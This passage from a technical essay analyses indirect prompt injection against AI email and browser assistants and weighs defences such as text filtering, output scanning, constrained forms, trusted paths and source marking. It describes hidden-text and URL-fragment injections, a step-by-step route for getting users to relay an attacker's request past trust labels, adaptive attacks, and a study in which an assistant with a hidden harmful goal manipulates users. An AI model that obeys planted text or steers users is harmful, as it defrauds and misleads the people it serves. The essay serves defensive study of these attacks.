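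*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case from the 1970s with a similar structure. Tymshare, a company that sold computer time, had a compiler (a program that translates other programs into machine code) with permission to write files in its home directory, because it kept usage statistics there. Users could give the compiler the name of a file for debugging output, and one user gave it the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the billing records were lost.

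Every check worked as designed. Hardy wrote that the compiler "serves two masters". It had some authority from each and could not specify which to use. In a false-alert attack, the deputy is the user who holds the password. Google's login page accepts the password because it is correct, much as the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write to the file.

The comparison does not extend to Hardy's remedy, the capability, which is an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The user would have had to supply a token for the output file and could not have produced one for the billing records, so the attack would have failed. A phone number is not a capability, because anyone can write one down and it grants no permission. The password is a little more like a capability, but the victim can read it aloud to anyone.

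Unlike a compiler, a person can also become suspicious or look up the real number. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, formally defines what it means for a program to be free of confused deputy attacks and relates this to integrity labels. That definition gives no assurance about a person, who can be talked into things.

The objection is strongest when the source is clear. If an assistant reports that an unknown sender claims to be Google and wants a call, and the user calls anyway, the user has made a poor decision knowing the relevant fact. A gateway has little justification for overruling it. The argument for intervening therefore supports controlling what the answer leads the user to believe about its source, but not supervising the user's calls and payments in general.

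### When the user repeats the attacker's request

Assuming that users speak for themselves also creates a way around the labels. Costa and colleagues treat the user's messages as trusted, as do most such designs. Willison noted in 2023 that the defence fails if someone can trick the user into pasting in untrusted content. Narisetty and colleagues describe the labels in that case as wrong at the source. Google acknowledges a version of the problem in its Workspace help page, noting that a user may unintentionally refer to an attacker's content in a prompt.

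An attacker can use the assistant's own answer to arrange this. Suppose the planted text gets the summary to end with a notice that the user must complete a security check by asking the assistant to forward their last ten emails to an "audit" address. Under the policies in the FIDES evaluation, the attack would go like this:

1. The email arrives with an untrusted label. FIDES keeps it and its summary in variables, so the planner's own conversation remains trusted.
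2. The developer has chosen to display untrusted summaries, so the user reads the notice.
3. The user copies the request into the chat. The assistant labels it trusted, because it came from the user.
4. The planner requests a send_email call. The audit address has no right to see the ten emails, so the confidentiality check fails.
5. The policy allows the call anyway, because it came from a trusted conversation and the designers assume that a user who breaks confidentiality in that setting means to.

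Costa and colleagues did not test this sequence, but it follows from their rules. In step 3, the words stay the same and only the label changes. The exception in step 5 exists because people sometimes need to send a document to someone new. A simpler planner, which keeps the untrusted email in its conversation, would block the call because the whole conversation has become untrusted. The user could get around that by starting a new chat, and the notice could include that instruction.

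Here the harmful action does pass through the gateway as a tool call, and the log correctly records that the user asked for it.

A gateway could make this harder by storing the answers it passes on. If an address in the user's request first appeared in an untrusted summary, the gateway could keep it labelled as untrusted. But users have ordinary reasons to repeat such an address, such as asking the assistant to reply to a customer, and here too the label can't distinguish the customer from the fraudster. Approval requests, in which the assistant asks the user to confirm an action, rely on the user's judgement, which the attacker has already influenced.

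### What the gateway can observe

A gateway that handles only tool calls does not receive the assistant's answer, but a developer can route the answer through it too. The gateway could then compare the answer with the email and find that a phone number in the summary came from hidden text written by a stranger. It could also record later tool calls. If the user returns at 09:40 and asks the assistant to find their account recovery codes, the request would normally look routine, but it becomes suspicious because a false security alert appeared 26 minutes earlier.

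Even with this view, matching works best for text that the model copies exactly, like a phone number. Narisetty and colleagues point out that software that monitors only the tools' inputs and outputs can't trace how the model used untrusted text in its hidden reasoning. If the model rewords a stranger's claim as advice, the gateway may detect that the email was in the model's input but not whether it shaped the advice.

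The gateway still cannot monitor a call on a private phone, so the logs can be identical whether the user ignored the warning or read out a password to the fraudster.

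## Filtering what the model reads and what it shows

A developer can't stop a user from making a phone call, but can try to block the false warning that leads to it. The developer can remove the planted text before the model reads it, or check the model's answer before the user sees it.

### Removing text that people can't see

The Gemini email worked because the model and the recipient read different texts. The most direct fix is to give both the same text.

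Figueroa advises providers to remove invisible text before it reaches the model. A program can work out from the email's HTML how the text would look, and delete any that has a font size of zero, is fully transparent, matches the background colour, or sits off the edge of the screen. Without the hidden text, Gemini would have received only the visible message, and its summary could not have included the attacker's phone number. The same filter would also have stopped Gibney's altered invoice.

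The filter has to delete the hidden text itself. Figueroa instead advises companies to strip or neutralise the styles that hide it. The instruction would then be visible in the email and the recipient might notice it, but Gemini would still receive it and might still follow it. Figueroa also suggests giving the model an instruction to ignore hidden content. The model would then have to work out from raw HTML what a person can see, and the attacker can put competing instructions in the same input.

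Any filter that relies on a list of forbidden text styles will miss some hidden text. An attacker can use letters one pixel high, or a grey so pale that nobody notices it. The filter can also remove legitimate text, such as white letters that are readable on a dark banner.

A more thorough method is to render the email as it would appear on a screen and give the model only the text in that image. Words that don't appear in the image don't reach the model, so the developer doesn't need to anticipate every trick for hiding text. This takes more computing, and someone still has to decide what counts as visible. A model may be able to read pale grey letters that a person would miss. Image descriptions written for blind users are deliberately invisible, but a blind person's assistant needs them.

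Even a perfect version of this filter would not stop attacks that use visible text, such as the calendar titles, Ahmed's forged email threads or the web pages with false airline numbers.

### A separate rule for web addresses

HashJack puts the planted text after the # in a web address. The page can be a bank's real page. A filter that cleans the page won't find the planted text, because it is only in the address, which the browser gives to the assistant separately.

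The simplest rule is to remove the fragment, meaning the # and everything after it, before the model receives the address. This loses little, though the assistant might not know which part of a page the user had jumped to or, in some web applications, which screen is open. A less strict rule would keep the fragment only if it matches the name of a section that exists on the page. This would block text that an attacker adds to a bank's link, because the attacker can't add a matching section to the bank's website.

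Neither rule covers the rest of the address. The part after a question mark can also hold a few sentences, and many websites ignore anything there that they don't recognise. Text is harder to hide there because the browser sends that part to the server and security tools along the way may be able to inspect it, but a cautious developer could still remove it. Event titles and shared file names raise the same problem, since an outsider may be able to write them and they reach the model without passing through a filter for web pages or email.

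### Detecting malicious content

Google says Gemini in Workspace warns users when it identifies content with security risks. Sometimes it leaves out the malicious part and answers from the rest, and sometimes it uses none of the user's content. If someone asks for a summary of several emails and one is malicious, Gemini may not respond at all. Google doesn't explain how Gemini recognises malicious content, so outsiders can't tell whether it checks for styling that hides text, suspicious wording or both.

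Refusing to answer is safe but gives attackers a new way to disrupt the assistant. Anyone who can send the user an email with a crude injection might be able to stop Gemini from summarizing the whole inbox. This is only a nuisance unless the user gives up on Gemini and pastes the emails into an assistant with weaker defenses.

When Permiso tested Copilot, Microsoft's protection was uneven, with Outlook more cautious than Teams. Microsoft has since patched the affected products, so those results may no longer apply.

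A detector that looks for instructions in outside content will also find a lot of innocent ones. Kang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis*, give the example of a professor's email about how to hand in homework. Their alternative, IntentGuard, checks which instructions the model intends to follow:

1. Software steers the model's reasoning so that it lists the instructions it is about to carry out.
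2. The software compares each listed instruction with every part of the input, to find where it came from.
3. If an instruction closely matches some outside content, the software either asks the user for confirmation or masks the passage and runs the model again.

The professor's email shouldn't trigger an alarm, because a model that summarises homework instructions doesn't plan to follow them. In a test with simulated web tasks, IntentGuard cut the success rate of one strong attack from 100% to 8.5%.

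Kang and colleagues point out that rules on an assistant's actions offer little protection against phishing links in an email summary. IntentGuard could help, because the order to add a link is an instruction the model intends to follow. It wouldn't help with a false invoice amount or a fake alert written as a plain statement, because the model can include either in a summary while following only the user's request.

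### How well current models resist

When planted text gets past the filters, the next defence is the model's own training. The security company Gray Swan tested that training in a public competition, together with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

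The participants could read the whole conversation before writing their planted text, and they knew which action they had to cause. A criminal sending emails to strangers would know much less, so Dziemian and colleagues regard their figures as an upper bound for attacks of this kind.

But the figures understate the risk in one way, because they count every failed draft, while a criminal with an account on the same assistant can test drafts in private and send only the one that works. When the researchers reran a selection of successful attacks, those against Claude and GPT models worked again on the same model at least half the time. The 44 selected attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 also worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. A success rate of 0.5% could therefore mean that an attacker needs about 200 tries to find a message that works on about half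 of the people who receive it.

To win the competition, participants usually had to make the assistant take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the answer. This differs from a false warning, which has to appear in the answer and needs no harmful action. Of the 41 scenarios, 39 included an automatic check for the action, and only two relied on the answer alone. In the scenario closest to an attack that acts through the user, a marketing email contains instructions for the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user then misses the deadline because the summary omits the message.

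Later models have done better on similar tests. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 prompt injection attempts in a restricted coding environment but did much worse when it operated a computer through its graphical interface. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on the newer Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, a safety report published with the model, says that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test reported. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra.

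| Model | Test | Tries allowed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan | 15 | 8.5% |

Success rates depend heavily on the number of attempts. Without safeguards, a single attempt against Opus 4.6's graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time, rising to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. GPT-6 Astra's 8.5% is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds in a given scenario, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's 8.5% in the competition is a rate per attempt, so the two aren't comparable. Gray Swan's benchmark reuses attacks from its competitions, so it can't measure how a model would respond to new ones.

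Software can now find new attacks faster than people can. OpenAI built an automated attacker called GPT-Red and tried it on GPT-5.1 in a copy of the competition. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, and human attackers succeeded in 13%. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to train later models. In OpenAI's own tests, the share of indirect attacks that its model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. Those tests also use GPT-Red, so Gray Swan's result is probably a better guide to how Astra would handle an unfamiliar attacker.

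### Attackers who know the defence

A 2025 study by Nasr and others raises the most serious doubt about filters and training. In it, adaptive attackers got past most of twelve published defences more than 90% of the time.

An adaptive attacker tries a message, looks at the result and rewrites the message until it works. One method in the study, which Kang and colleagues also used, has a language model do the rewriting. If a defence has been tested only on a fixed set of old messages, its score is weak evidence of how well it will stop adaptive attackers.

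Email suits an adaptive attacker because they can test drafts without contacting a victim. To get a false warning into Gemini's summaries, they can send drafts to their own Gmail account and read each summary. Even if only one draft in a thousand works, one is enough. The vendor might notice an account that asks for a thousand summaries of nearly identical warnings, but the attacker can spread the work over several accounts.

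### Whether injection can always succeed

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that better detection can't solve the whole problem. One of their examples is an email that asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. Nothing in the wording is suspicious. Whether the request is legitimate or an attack depends on whether the approval is real, which the assistant may have no way to check.

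Their proof compares two situations in which the assistant has the same information when it decides. In the first, the requested action is appropriate. In the second, an attacker has invented the claim that makes it seem appropriate. The assistant must therefore act with the same probability, p, in both, so it carries out the attack with probability p and wrongly refuses the honest request with probability 1 − p. These error rates add up to 1, so the designer can reduce one only by increasing the other.

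The proof depends on such a pair of situations existing. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say they haven't shown that one always will, because the assistant may be able to tell the two situations apart by checking a signed approval or the company's records. They expect attackers to keep finding claims that nobody has arranged to verify. This prediction is plausible, but it isn't part of the proof.

Their experiments support the narrower point that wording alone isn't enough. They wrote 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in a single clause. One email in each pair claimed that someone had already authorised the user's assistant to reply, and the other said only that a reply from the assistant would be fine. Two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's injection detector, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling them apart, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The test was hard because neither email contained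 the typical phrases of an injection and the detectors had no information about what the user had authorised.

In a test of adaptive attacks, a language model wrote emails meant to get an assistant to send a message without the user's permission, and revised them after each failure. The attacking model succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. Its most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user, which the assistant treated as real.

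The argument applies less strongly to false security alerts than to invoices. When an email claims that Google has detected a break-in, Google's assistant could in principle check the account's records, or at least check whether Google sent the email. It could also attribute the claim to the sender instead of repeating the alert or dropping it. A new supplier's bank details are harder to check because the company may have no record to compare them with. Even a summary that correctly attributes the details to the sender can lead the user to pay a fraudster.

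Training a model to ignore injections can apparently also make it less likely to warn the user about them. In a side result, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian asked two models to summarise emails containing 4,300 human-written injections and to flag anything suspicious. Neither model obeyed an injection by sending an email, but the ordinary model flagged 89.8% of the injections, while a version of it trained to resist them flagged only 54.6%. When a model ignores an injection without flagging it, the summary leaves the injection out, but a user who then opens the email has had no warning about it.

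### Scanning the answer

A developer can check the assistant's output for signs of an attack instead of trying to recognise every kind of planted text. Figueroa proposes a filter that scans Gemini's output for phone numbers, web addresses and urgent security language, and flags or suppresses any answer that contains them. It would have caught the false Gmail warning, which included a phone number and said the user's password had been compromised. It would also work wherever the planted text came from, whether an email, a web address or a calendar.

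Honest answers also contain the things the filter flags. A dentist's reminder has a phone number, and a bank's real fraud alert is an urgent message about security. The filter can't determine whether an alert it recognises is true.

Because poisoned emails are rare, even a fairly accurate filter would mostly raise false alarms. Suppose an assistant writes a million summaries, ten of which contain a false warning, and the filter detects 95% of the false warnings but wrongly flags 5% of the clean summaries. It would catch nine or ten false warnings but also flag about 50,000 clean summaries, so only about one alert in 5,300 would be correct.

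In general, if π is the share of summaries with a false warning, d the share of those that the filter detects, and f the share of clean summaries that it wrongly flags, then

share of alerts that are correct = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

With these numbers, raising the detection rate to 100% would add only half a correct alert on average. Reducing f helps much more, but half of the alerts would be correct only if the filter wrongly flagged no more than about one clean summary in 105,000.

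Someone who reads 20 summaries a day would get a false alarm about once a day and a correct alert about once every 14 years. They would very likely have stopped paying attention to the alerts by then. Suppressing the answers instead would withhold information from about 50,000 people, including some who needed to call the dentist. During a large attack, with 1,000 poisoned summaries in the million, a higher share of alerts would be correct, about one in 54.

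A developer could flag only answers that combine a phone number with urgent security language. This filter would allow an answer that gives a dentist's phone number, but an attacker could get around it by writing more calmly. For example, a note saying that the user's account manager has a question about their renewal, with a number to call, would pass the filter and might bring in just as many calls.

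### Checking numbers and commands

The filter can get some evidence about whether an answer is true by comparing each phone number in it with a verified directory. If the answer gives a number for Google and the directory lists different ones, the software can block the number or replace it with the right one.

In the same example, suppose the directory check wrongly flags only 0.1% of clean summaries, mostly because of new numbers and local branches. Suppose also that six of the ten false warnings give a phone number for a company in the directory, so the check catches them. It then raises about 1,000 false alerts and six correct ones, so about one alert in 170 is correct. That share is about thirty times higher than the first filter's, but the check misses four false warnings, while the first filter missed at most one.

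The four might use a link instead of a number, claim to come from the user's own IT department, or name a plumber whom no directory lists. A stricter rule could block every number that isn't in the directory, but it would also block the real plumber's number. The directory also has to get its numbers from the companies themselves, because numbers collected from the web would include the false airline numbers that scammers have already planted there.

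Another check requires every phone number in the answer to appear in text the user could see. It would have blocked the number in the Gemini email, which was only in the hidden span. It would also catch HashJack if it compared the answer with the text of the bank's page but not the URL, and it catches numbers that the model made up. False alarms should be rare if the software ignores differences in spacing and punctuation, since a faithful summary copies its numbers from the visible text. But the check would miss a number that the attacker put where the user could see it.

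Blocking commands is more practical in some products than in others. Hardly anyone needs a PowerShell command in an email summary, so a developer could forbid them there without inconveniencing many users. The same rule for web page summaries might have stopped CloudSEK's attack, but it would also remove commands from summaries of computer repair guides, where they are the most useful part. The Mac user in Huntress' case had searched for how to clear disk space and wanted a command. An attacker can also get around a simple rule by describing the steps in ordinary sentences, although each extra step gives the user another chance to make a mistake or give up.

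### Restricting the form of the answer

The strictest control limits what an answer can contain. Dziemian and colleagues recommend published design patterns for assistants that constrain what the model can do and keep untrusted input from steering it. A developer can apply the same idea to the text that the user reads. In place of a free summary, the assistant might fill in a short form for each email:

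- whether the sender is in the user's contacts
- the topic, from a list of 20
- whether the email asks for a reply

Ordinary software can fill in the first field without the model. The other two can carry very little information from the attacker. A choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits, so a topic from the list carries about 4.3 bits and a yes-or-no answer carries one. A ten-digit phone number needs about 33 bits, so the model can't fit one into the form, however persuasive the planted text is.

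The attacker can still influence the form. Planted text might get the model to choose "account security" as the topic and mark the email as needing a reply, so that the user opens it. But the user then reads the attacker's message in the email itself, with the sender's address above it, so the assistant's credibility helps the attacker less.

The form is also much less useful than a summary. A user who wants to know what a customer is complaining about won't learn it from a list of 20 topics. Adding fields for dates and amounts would help, but an attacker could then alter those. One compromise is to write free-text summaries only of emails from known contacts and use the form for all other emails. That works for a person who mostly hears from colleagues, but a sales team that mostly hears from strangers would still get the form for most of its email.

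### Harmful answers that stay on task

All the checks so far look for something out of place, such as a stray phone number or a command in an email summary. An attacker can avoid them by asking for a small change to the answer the user wanted. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, call this a near-target attack and built a benchmark to test it. In their introductory example, a user asks for a public announcement of a workshop that starts at 10 a.m. Planted text tells the assistant to write the announcement but give the time as 11 a.m.

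Gong and colleagues took about 1,400 tasks from existing collections, including answering questions, summarising and completing computer code. For each task, a language model received a correct answer and wrote altered versions of it, with instructions meant to produce them. Some versions were simply wrong. Others were harmful to act on:

- A person asks how to measure electric current, and the answer tells a lab worker to connect the meter across the terminals of an electrolysis cell, which can send a dangerous current through the meter.
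- A programmer asks for the next line of code, and the answer turns off a security check on network connections.

For comparison, the researchers used ordinary injections unrelated to the task. One is a message telling the user to log in with their email address at a false website, a crude version of the false alert. The researchers tested each model with three attacks of each kind per task, and the table shows the share of tasks on which at least one worked.

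| Model | Unrelated attack | Incorrect answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% | 19.2% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% | 33.0% | 13.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9% | 35.7% | 12.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1% | 36.2% | 14.5% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.2% | 36.7% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5% | 51.3% | 32.8% |

Every model was more vulnerable to near-target attacks than to unrelated ones. Claude Opus 5, which resisted every attack in the 129 browser scenarios, gave the wrong answer the attacker wanted on almost a fifth of the tasks. Meta-SecAlign did so on more than a third, despite special training against prompt injection. In the code-completion tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all the unrelated attacks but wrote a harmful line in about half of the tasks under near-target attacks.

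The attacks were also fairly simple. Each was a single plain instruction at a random place in the document, not adapted to any particular model. An attacker who rewrote the instructions after each failure would probably do better. A system message also told the models that the document was untrusted. On the other hand, the model that wrote the attacks knew the user's question and a correct answer. Someone who plants text in an email can guess that the user will ask for a summary, but someone who plants it in a web page may not be able to guess the question.

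Some of the successful attacks might do little damage. Many of the planned incorrect answers would cause no loss to anyone, such as the one that says the adrenal gland produces only adrenaline. Three experts reviewed a sample of the planned answers and agreed that about 91% of those meant to be incorrect were wrong and about 87% of those meant to be harmful were harmful.

Gong and colleagues also caution that their results don't show that staying on task helps an attacker with a fixed goal. A fraudster who needs the user to call has to get a phone number into the answer, and a summary of a project update may have no natural place for one. Near-target attacks better suit goals that the user's task already includes, such as a payment to a supplier or a line of code that a programmer is about to run.

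For those goals, the output checks offer very little protection. The false announcement contains no phone number, link or command, and its tone is calm. If the planted text is in plain view, "11 a.m." appears in the visible source. A form with a field for the starting time would accept either 10 or 11. To catch the error, the software needs to check the fact against a second record that the attacker can't change, like the organiser's calendar or, for an invoice, the company's purchase order. No such record exists for most questions people ask an assistant.

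## Showing the user which words came from outside

Software often can't check whether an answer is true, but it may be able to show the user who wrote the words in it. A person who sees that an alert about their Google account came from a stranger's email has good reason to ignore it. This works only if the attacker can't forge the sign that shows their source. Operating systems faced the same problem with passwords decades ago.

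### Login screens and browser windows

Suppose an attacker leaves a shared computer running a program that draws a perfect copy of the login screen. The next person types in their password, and the program saves it for the attacker. Even someone who looked closely couldn't tell the copy from the real screen.

The remedy is a trusted path, a channel between user and system that other parties cannot imitate or write into. On Windows, the user can press Ctrl+Alt+Del before signing in. Only the kernel, the core of the operating system, can detect that combination, so pressing it brings up the real login screen. According to *Interactive logon*, Microsoft's guide to the setting that controls whether this step is required, users who don't have to press the keys are open to malware that imitates the sign-in box. In its 1985 criteria for rating secure computers, the US Department of Defense required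 a trusted path for logging in at the three highest ratings.

The keys don't protect someone who types into a false login screen without pressing them first, so users have to learn to distrust a login box that appears before they press the keys.

Web browsers have to keep their own controls apart from pages that strangers wrote. *Trusted Paths for Browsers* (2005) credits Felten and others with showing in 1997 that a malicious site could forge many of the signs people use to recognise a website.

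The usual defence is a boundary on the screen. *The Line of Death* (2017), a post on the blog text/plain by someone who had worked on Internet Explorer, is named after this boundary. A web page can draw anything below the line but can't draw on the browser's toolbar above it.

Even above the line, the page chooses its own title and icon, and its owner chooses most of the address. A page can also display a picture of an entire browser window, with a false toolbar and address bar. In about 2007, a financial company passed a screenshot of such a page around its information security department, and nobody there could tell that the window was false. The blogger could tell only because it had the colours of an older version of Windows. Pages that fill the whole screen leave no toolbar to check, and on most phones an app can draw on any part of the screen.

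Email services can make the same mistake. Outlook.com told users when a message came from a trusted sender, but it put this notice in the area that displays the email itself. Phishers added copies of the notice to their own emails.

### Keeping alerts out of answers

*Security Surfaces* (text/plain, 2025) defines a security surface as a part of the interface that people rely on to make a security decision. An area whose contents an attacker controls can't be one, and usually nothing on the screen warns people of this. An assistant's answer is such an area whenever the model has read outside content, because planted text can influence any sentence of the answer.

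A product with a trusted path would therefore never put a genuine account alert in an answer. It could reserve a strip at the top of the window for alerts, with these rules:

- Ordinary software decides when to show an alert, using the account's own records.
- The alert has fixed wording and includes no text from emails or web pages.
- The model can't write in the strip, and nothing in an answer can cover it.

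The second rule has a precedent in Chromium's *Security Considerations for Browser UI*, design guidance from the open-source project behind Chrome. When a website asks for permission to use the camera, for example, the browser doesn't let the site add its own explanation to the request, because an attacker could use the explanation to mislead people.

In the Gmail attack, the false warning would still appear in Gemini's answer, but the strip would be empty. A user who knew the rule would recognise the warning as false, but one who didn't would see the same warning and phone number as before and get no protection, like the person who types a password without pressing the keys. This weakness is serious because Chromium reports from its own research that people don't understand the line between browser and page very well. They rely more on familiarity and on visual cues such as logos and account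 names than on position. An attacker could ask the model to supply some of those cues, such as the user's name.

Forgery also does more damage in an assistant's answer than in a browser. A website can draw a fake permission request, but clicking "Allow" on it grants nothing because the request didn't come from the browser. A fake alert that gives a phone number works as well as a genuine one if the user calls, because the software doesn't have to grant anything.

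Chromium's designers prefer warnings to reassuring signs, partly because attackers usually have less reason to forge a warning. They acknowledge technical support scams as an exception, since these show false browser warnings to sell useless repairs. The false Gmail alert falls under the same exception, so preferring warnings offers little protection against it.

A reserved strip would still make the answer easier to filter. An honest summary may need to report a bank's fraud alert, but it would never need to announce a break-in on Google's behalf. The software could block or reword any such announcement, although an attacker might avoid the filter by claiming to be the user's IT department. An assistant that speaks its answers has no strip, so it would need something like a reserved sound that the model can't play.

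### What current products show

Gemini's genuine security notices appear in the same place as its answers. Google tells administrators that users may see "A security risk was identified and blocked" if all the content they asked about is suspicious, or a notice that some content was excluded if only part of it is. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) shows a yellow banner and a "Learn more" link in place of a blocked answer. It also shows a Gmail summary with "suspicious link removed" where a link had been.

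These notices are useful, but people who see them may also come to expect security messages in a conversation with Gemini. An attacker can copy the wording into a fake notice and add a phone number. The yellow banner is probably harder to copy, since planted text can influence what the model writes but not how the product displays a banner. The user would still have to remember what a real notice looks like. In its descriptions, Google doesn't mention a place reserved for alerts, or marks in a summary that show which sentences came from a stranger.

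ChatGPT's website didn't mark outside content either when Permiso tested it in 2026. Edge's confirmation dialog is closer to a trusted path, because the browser draws it, but it covers only links.

Researchers have applied trusted paths to assistants that act for the user. In *WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026), the browser asks for consent through its own interface, and only for the most sensitive operations, so that people don't tire of the questions. In *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026), Irshad, Mughees and colleagues build the approval request from the action the browser is about to take, not from the model's description of it, and show it in the browser's own frame. Neither method transfers easily to a false alert that gives the user a number to call, because the software has no pending action to describe, only the words in the answer.

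### Tracing an answer to its sources

*Origin Is All You Need* (2026) points out that an application can identify the source of each part of the model's input because the application assembled it. The model's answer doesn't include that information. Suppose the model reads emails from Ana, Ben and a stranger, then writes, "The team meets on Thursday, and everyone should confirm their bank details first." The first half may come from Ana and the second from the stranger, but the model generated every word with all three emails in its input. If it paraphrased them, the software can't find the source by searching the emails for the same words.

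The model can name its sources, but it may get them wrong. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a 2023 audit of commercial AI search engines, in which citations fully supported only about half of the generated sentences. Planted text might also cause the model to attribute a false alert to Google.

*Attributable by Construction* (2026) describes a method that keeps track of sources from the start:

1. The system extracts claims from the documents, each with a quotation that software finds in the original text.
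2. It groups equivalent claims from different documents and looks for conflicts.
3. It selects the claims to include and writes the summary from them.
4. It checks whether the quoted passages support each sentence.

Every sentence then points to a particular passage, but the passage may not support the sentence. The system may misread a passage, find the same words in the wrong place or merge claims that differ slightly. Merging claims could help a fraudster. If a supplier's email says to pay by Friday and a stranger's email says to pay by Friday into a new account, the system could combine the two and name the supplier as the source of the stranger's account number.

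Exact strings are easier to trace. *ROPE* (2026) describes a defence that matches values such as web domains to the entries they came from, and always compares the whole value. A trusted text that mentions the domain "notevil" therefore doesn't count as a source for "evil". An assistant's display could use the same kind of matching to mark the parts of an answer that a user is most likely to act on:

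| Part of the answer | How software can trace it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Phone number | Compare the digits, ignoring spaces | The model adds a country code or writes the number in words |
| Web address | Compare the whole address | The address forwards the user somewhere else |
| Command | Compare the characters | The model changes the command or describes it in steps |
| Amount or date | Compare the value | The same value appears elsewhere with a different meaning |
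| Paraphrased advice | List everything the model read | The list is too long to help |

The problem with amounts is serious in large collections. *Beyond fabrication* concerns research papers written by AI, where the same number may appear for different quantities among thousands of recorded results. An inbox has fewer numbers, but €5,000 could easily appear in both a real invoice and a stranger's demand. The display should then show both sources instead of picking one.

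A label for the whole answer avoids most of these difficulties. If the model has read only one email, the software can put "Summary of an email from an unknown sender" above the answer, and this remains true however the model words it. The 1985 defence criteria similarly had the system print a secrecy label at the top and bottom of each page, rather than label every sentence. But if the label lists 30 senders, the user can't tell from it which one is asking for a phone call.

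Marks can also mislead people about the text around them. If the software marks only the numbers it can trace to strangers, a number it fails to trace will look safe. It would be better to mark every number, link and command as unconfirmed unless the software finds it in a trusted source. Li and colleagues found that security warnings often increased people's trust in an assistant, so even accurate marks might make the rest of an answer seem more reliable than it is. The software also has to draw the marks itself, because a mark written in the answer's text would be as easy to forge as Outlook.com's notice.

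People can use sources well when they are already examining an answer. In a lab study, *Attribution Gradients* (2025) tested citations that open in steps, showing first the relevant excerpt and then the evidence behind it. Participants revised AI-generated claims substantially better with this design, for about as much effort as with a chatbot that answers questions about papers. But someone skimming an email summary may never open a citation.

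### Marking manipulative passages

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested whether marking passages in an assistant's replies helps people resist its attempts to influence them. Their interface, DISARM, marks manipulative passages rather than text from outside sources, but the experiment is large and measures whether people intend to follow the advice.

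The researchers recruited people in the US through Prolific, a website for online studies, and analysed responses from 488 of them. Each participant chose a topic and asked for advice from an assistant with a hidden, harmful goal. For example, the assistant might push someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. Participants sent seven to ten messages. The researchers randomly assigned 250 people to an ordinary chat and 238 to the same assistant with DISARM.

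After the assistant's third reply, DISARM showed a notice in the middle of the screen warning that the chatbot could be manipulative, followed by a short tutorial. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply named the kind of pressure it used. The user could open the reply to see the relevant phrase, an explanation and the possible hidden goal, and could also read a summary of the whole conversation. Only the notice and the tutorial were compulsory.

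The table shows average results. The ratings run from 1 to 7, and the change in belief is on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Ordinary chat | With DISARM |
|---|---|---|
| Change in belief towards the assistant's goal | 15.3 points | 3.3 points |
| Trust that the assistant had good intentions | 5.02 | 3.51 |
| Advice was accurate | 4.91 | 3.76 |
| Advice was biased | 4.30 | 5.55 |
| Intention to act on some of the advice | 4.24 | 3.23 |
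| The same intention, after researchers revealed the goal | 3.63 | 2.81 |

DISARM reduced the change in belief by 78%. It also lowered people's trust in the assistant's intentions by 0.84 standard deviations, but their intention to act by only 0.52. Some people evidently thought worse of the assistant but still planned to use its advice, much as some participants in the simulated Windows laptop experiment followed chatbot instructions they distrusted.

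Timing may matter too. When people in the ordinary chat learned about the hidden goal afterwards, their average intention to act fell to 3.63, still higher than the 3.23 among people who had seen the marks during the conversation but did not yet know the goal for certain. A false security alert leaves less time for a warning, because it can appear in the first answer, and DISARM's notice appeared only after the third.

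The marks were also better than a real product could currently provide. The assistant planned its tactic before writing each reply, and DISARM took its marks from that plan. When the researchers tried to have a language model detect the tactics from the text alone, its agreement with two human annotators was barely above chance, with scores from 0.010 to 0.106 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two humans agreed only moderately with each other.

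Source marks avoid this problem, since software can establish that a phone number came from a stranger's email without judging whether the email is manipulative. But "from an unknown sender" is a much weaker warning than "this chatbot could be manipulative", so DISARM's results can't show how well source marks would work. Smith and colleagues also tested all the parts of DISARM together, and the compulsory notice may have had more effect than the optional marks.

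### Passive marks and interruptions

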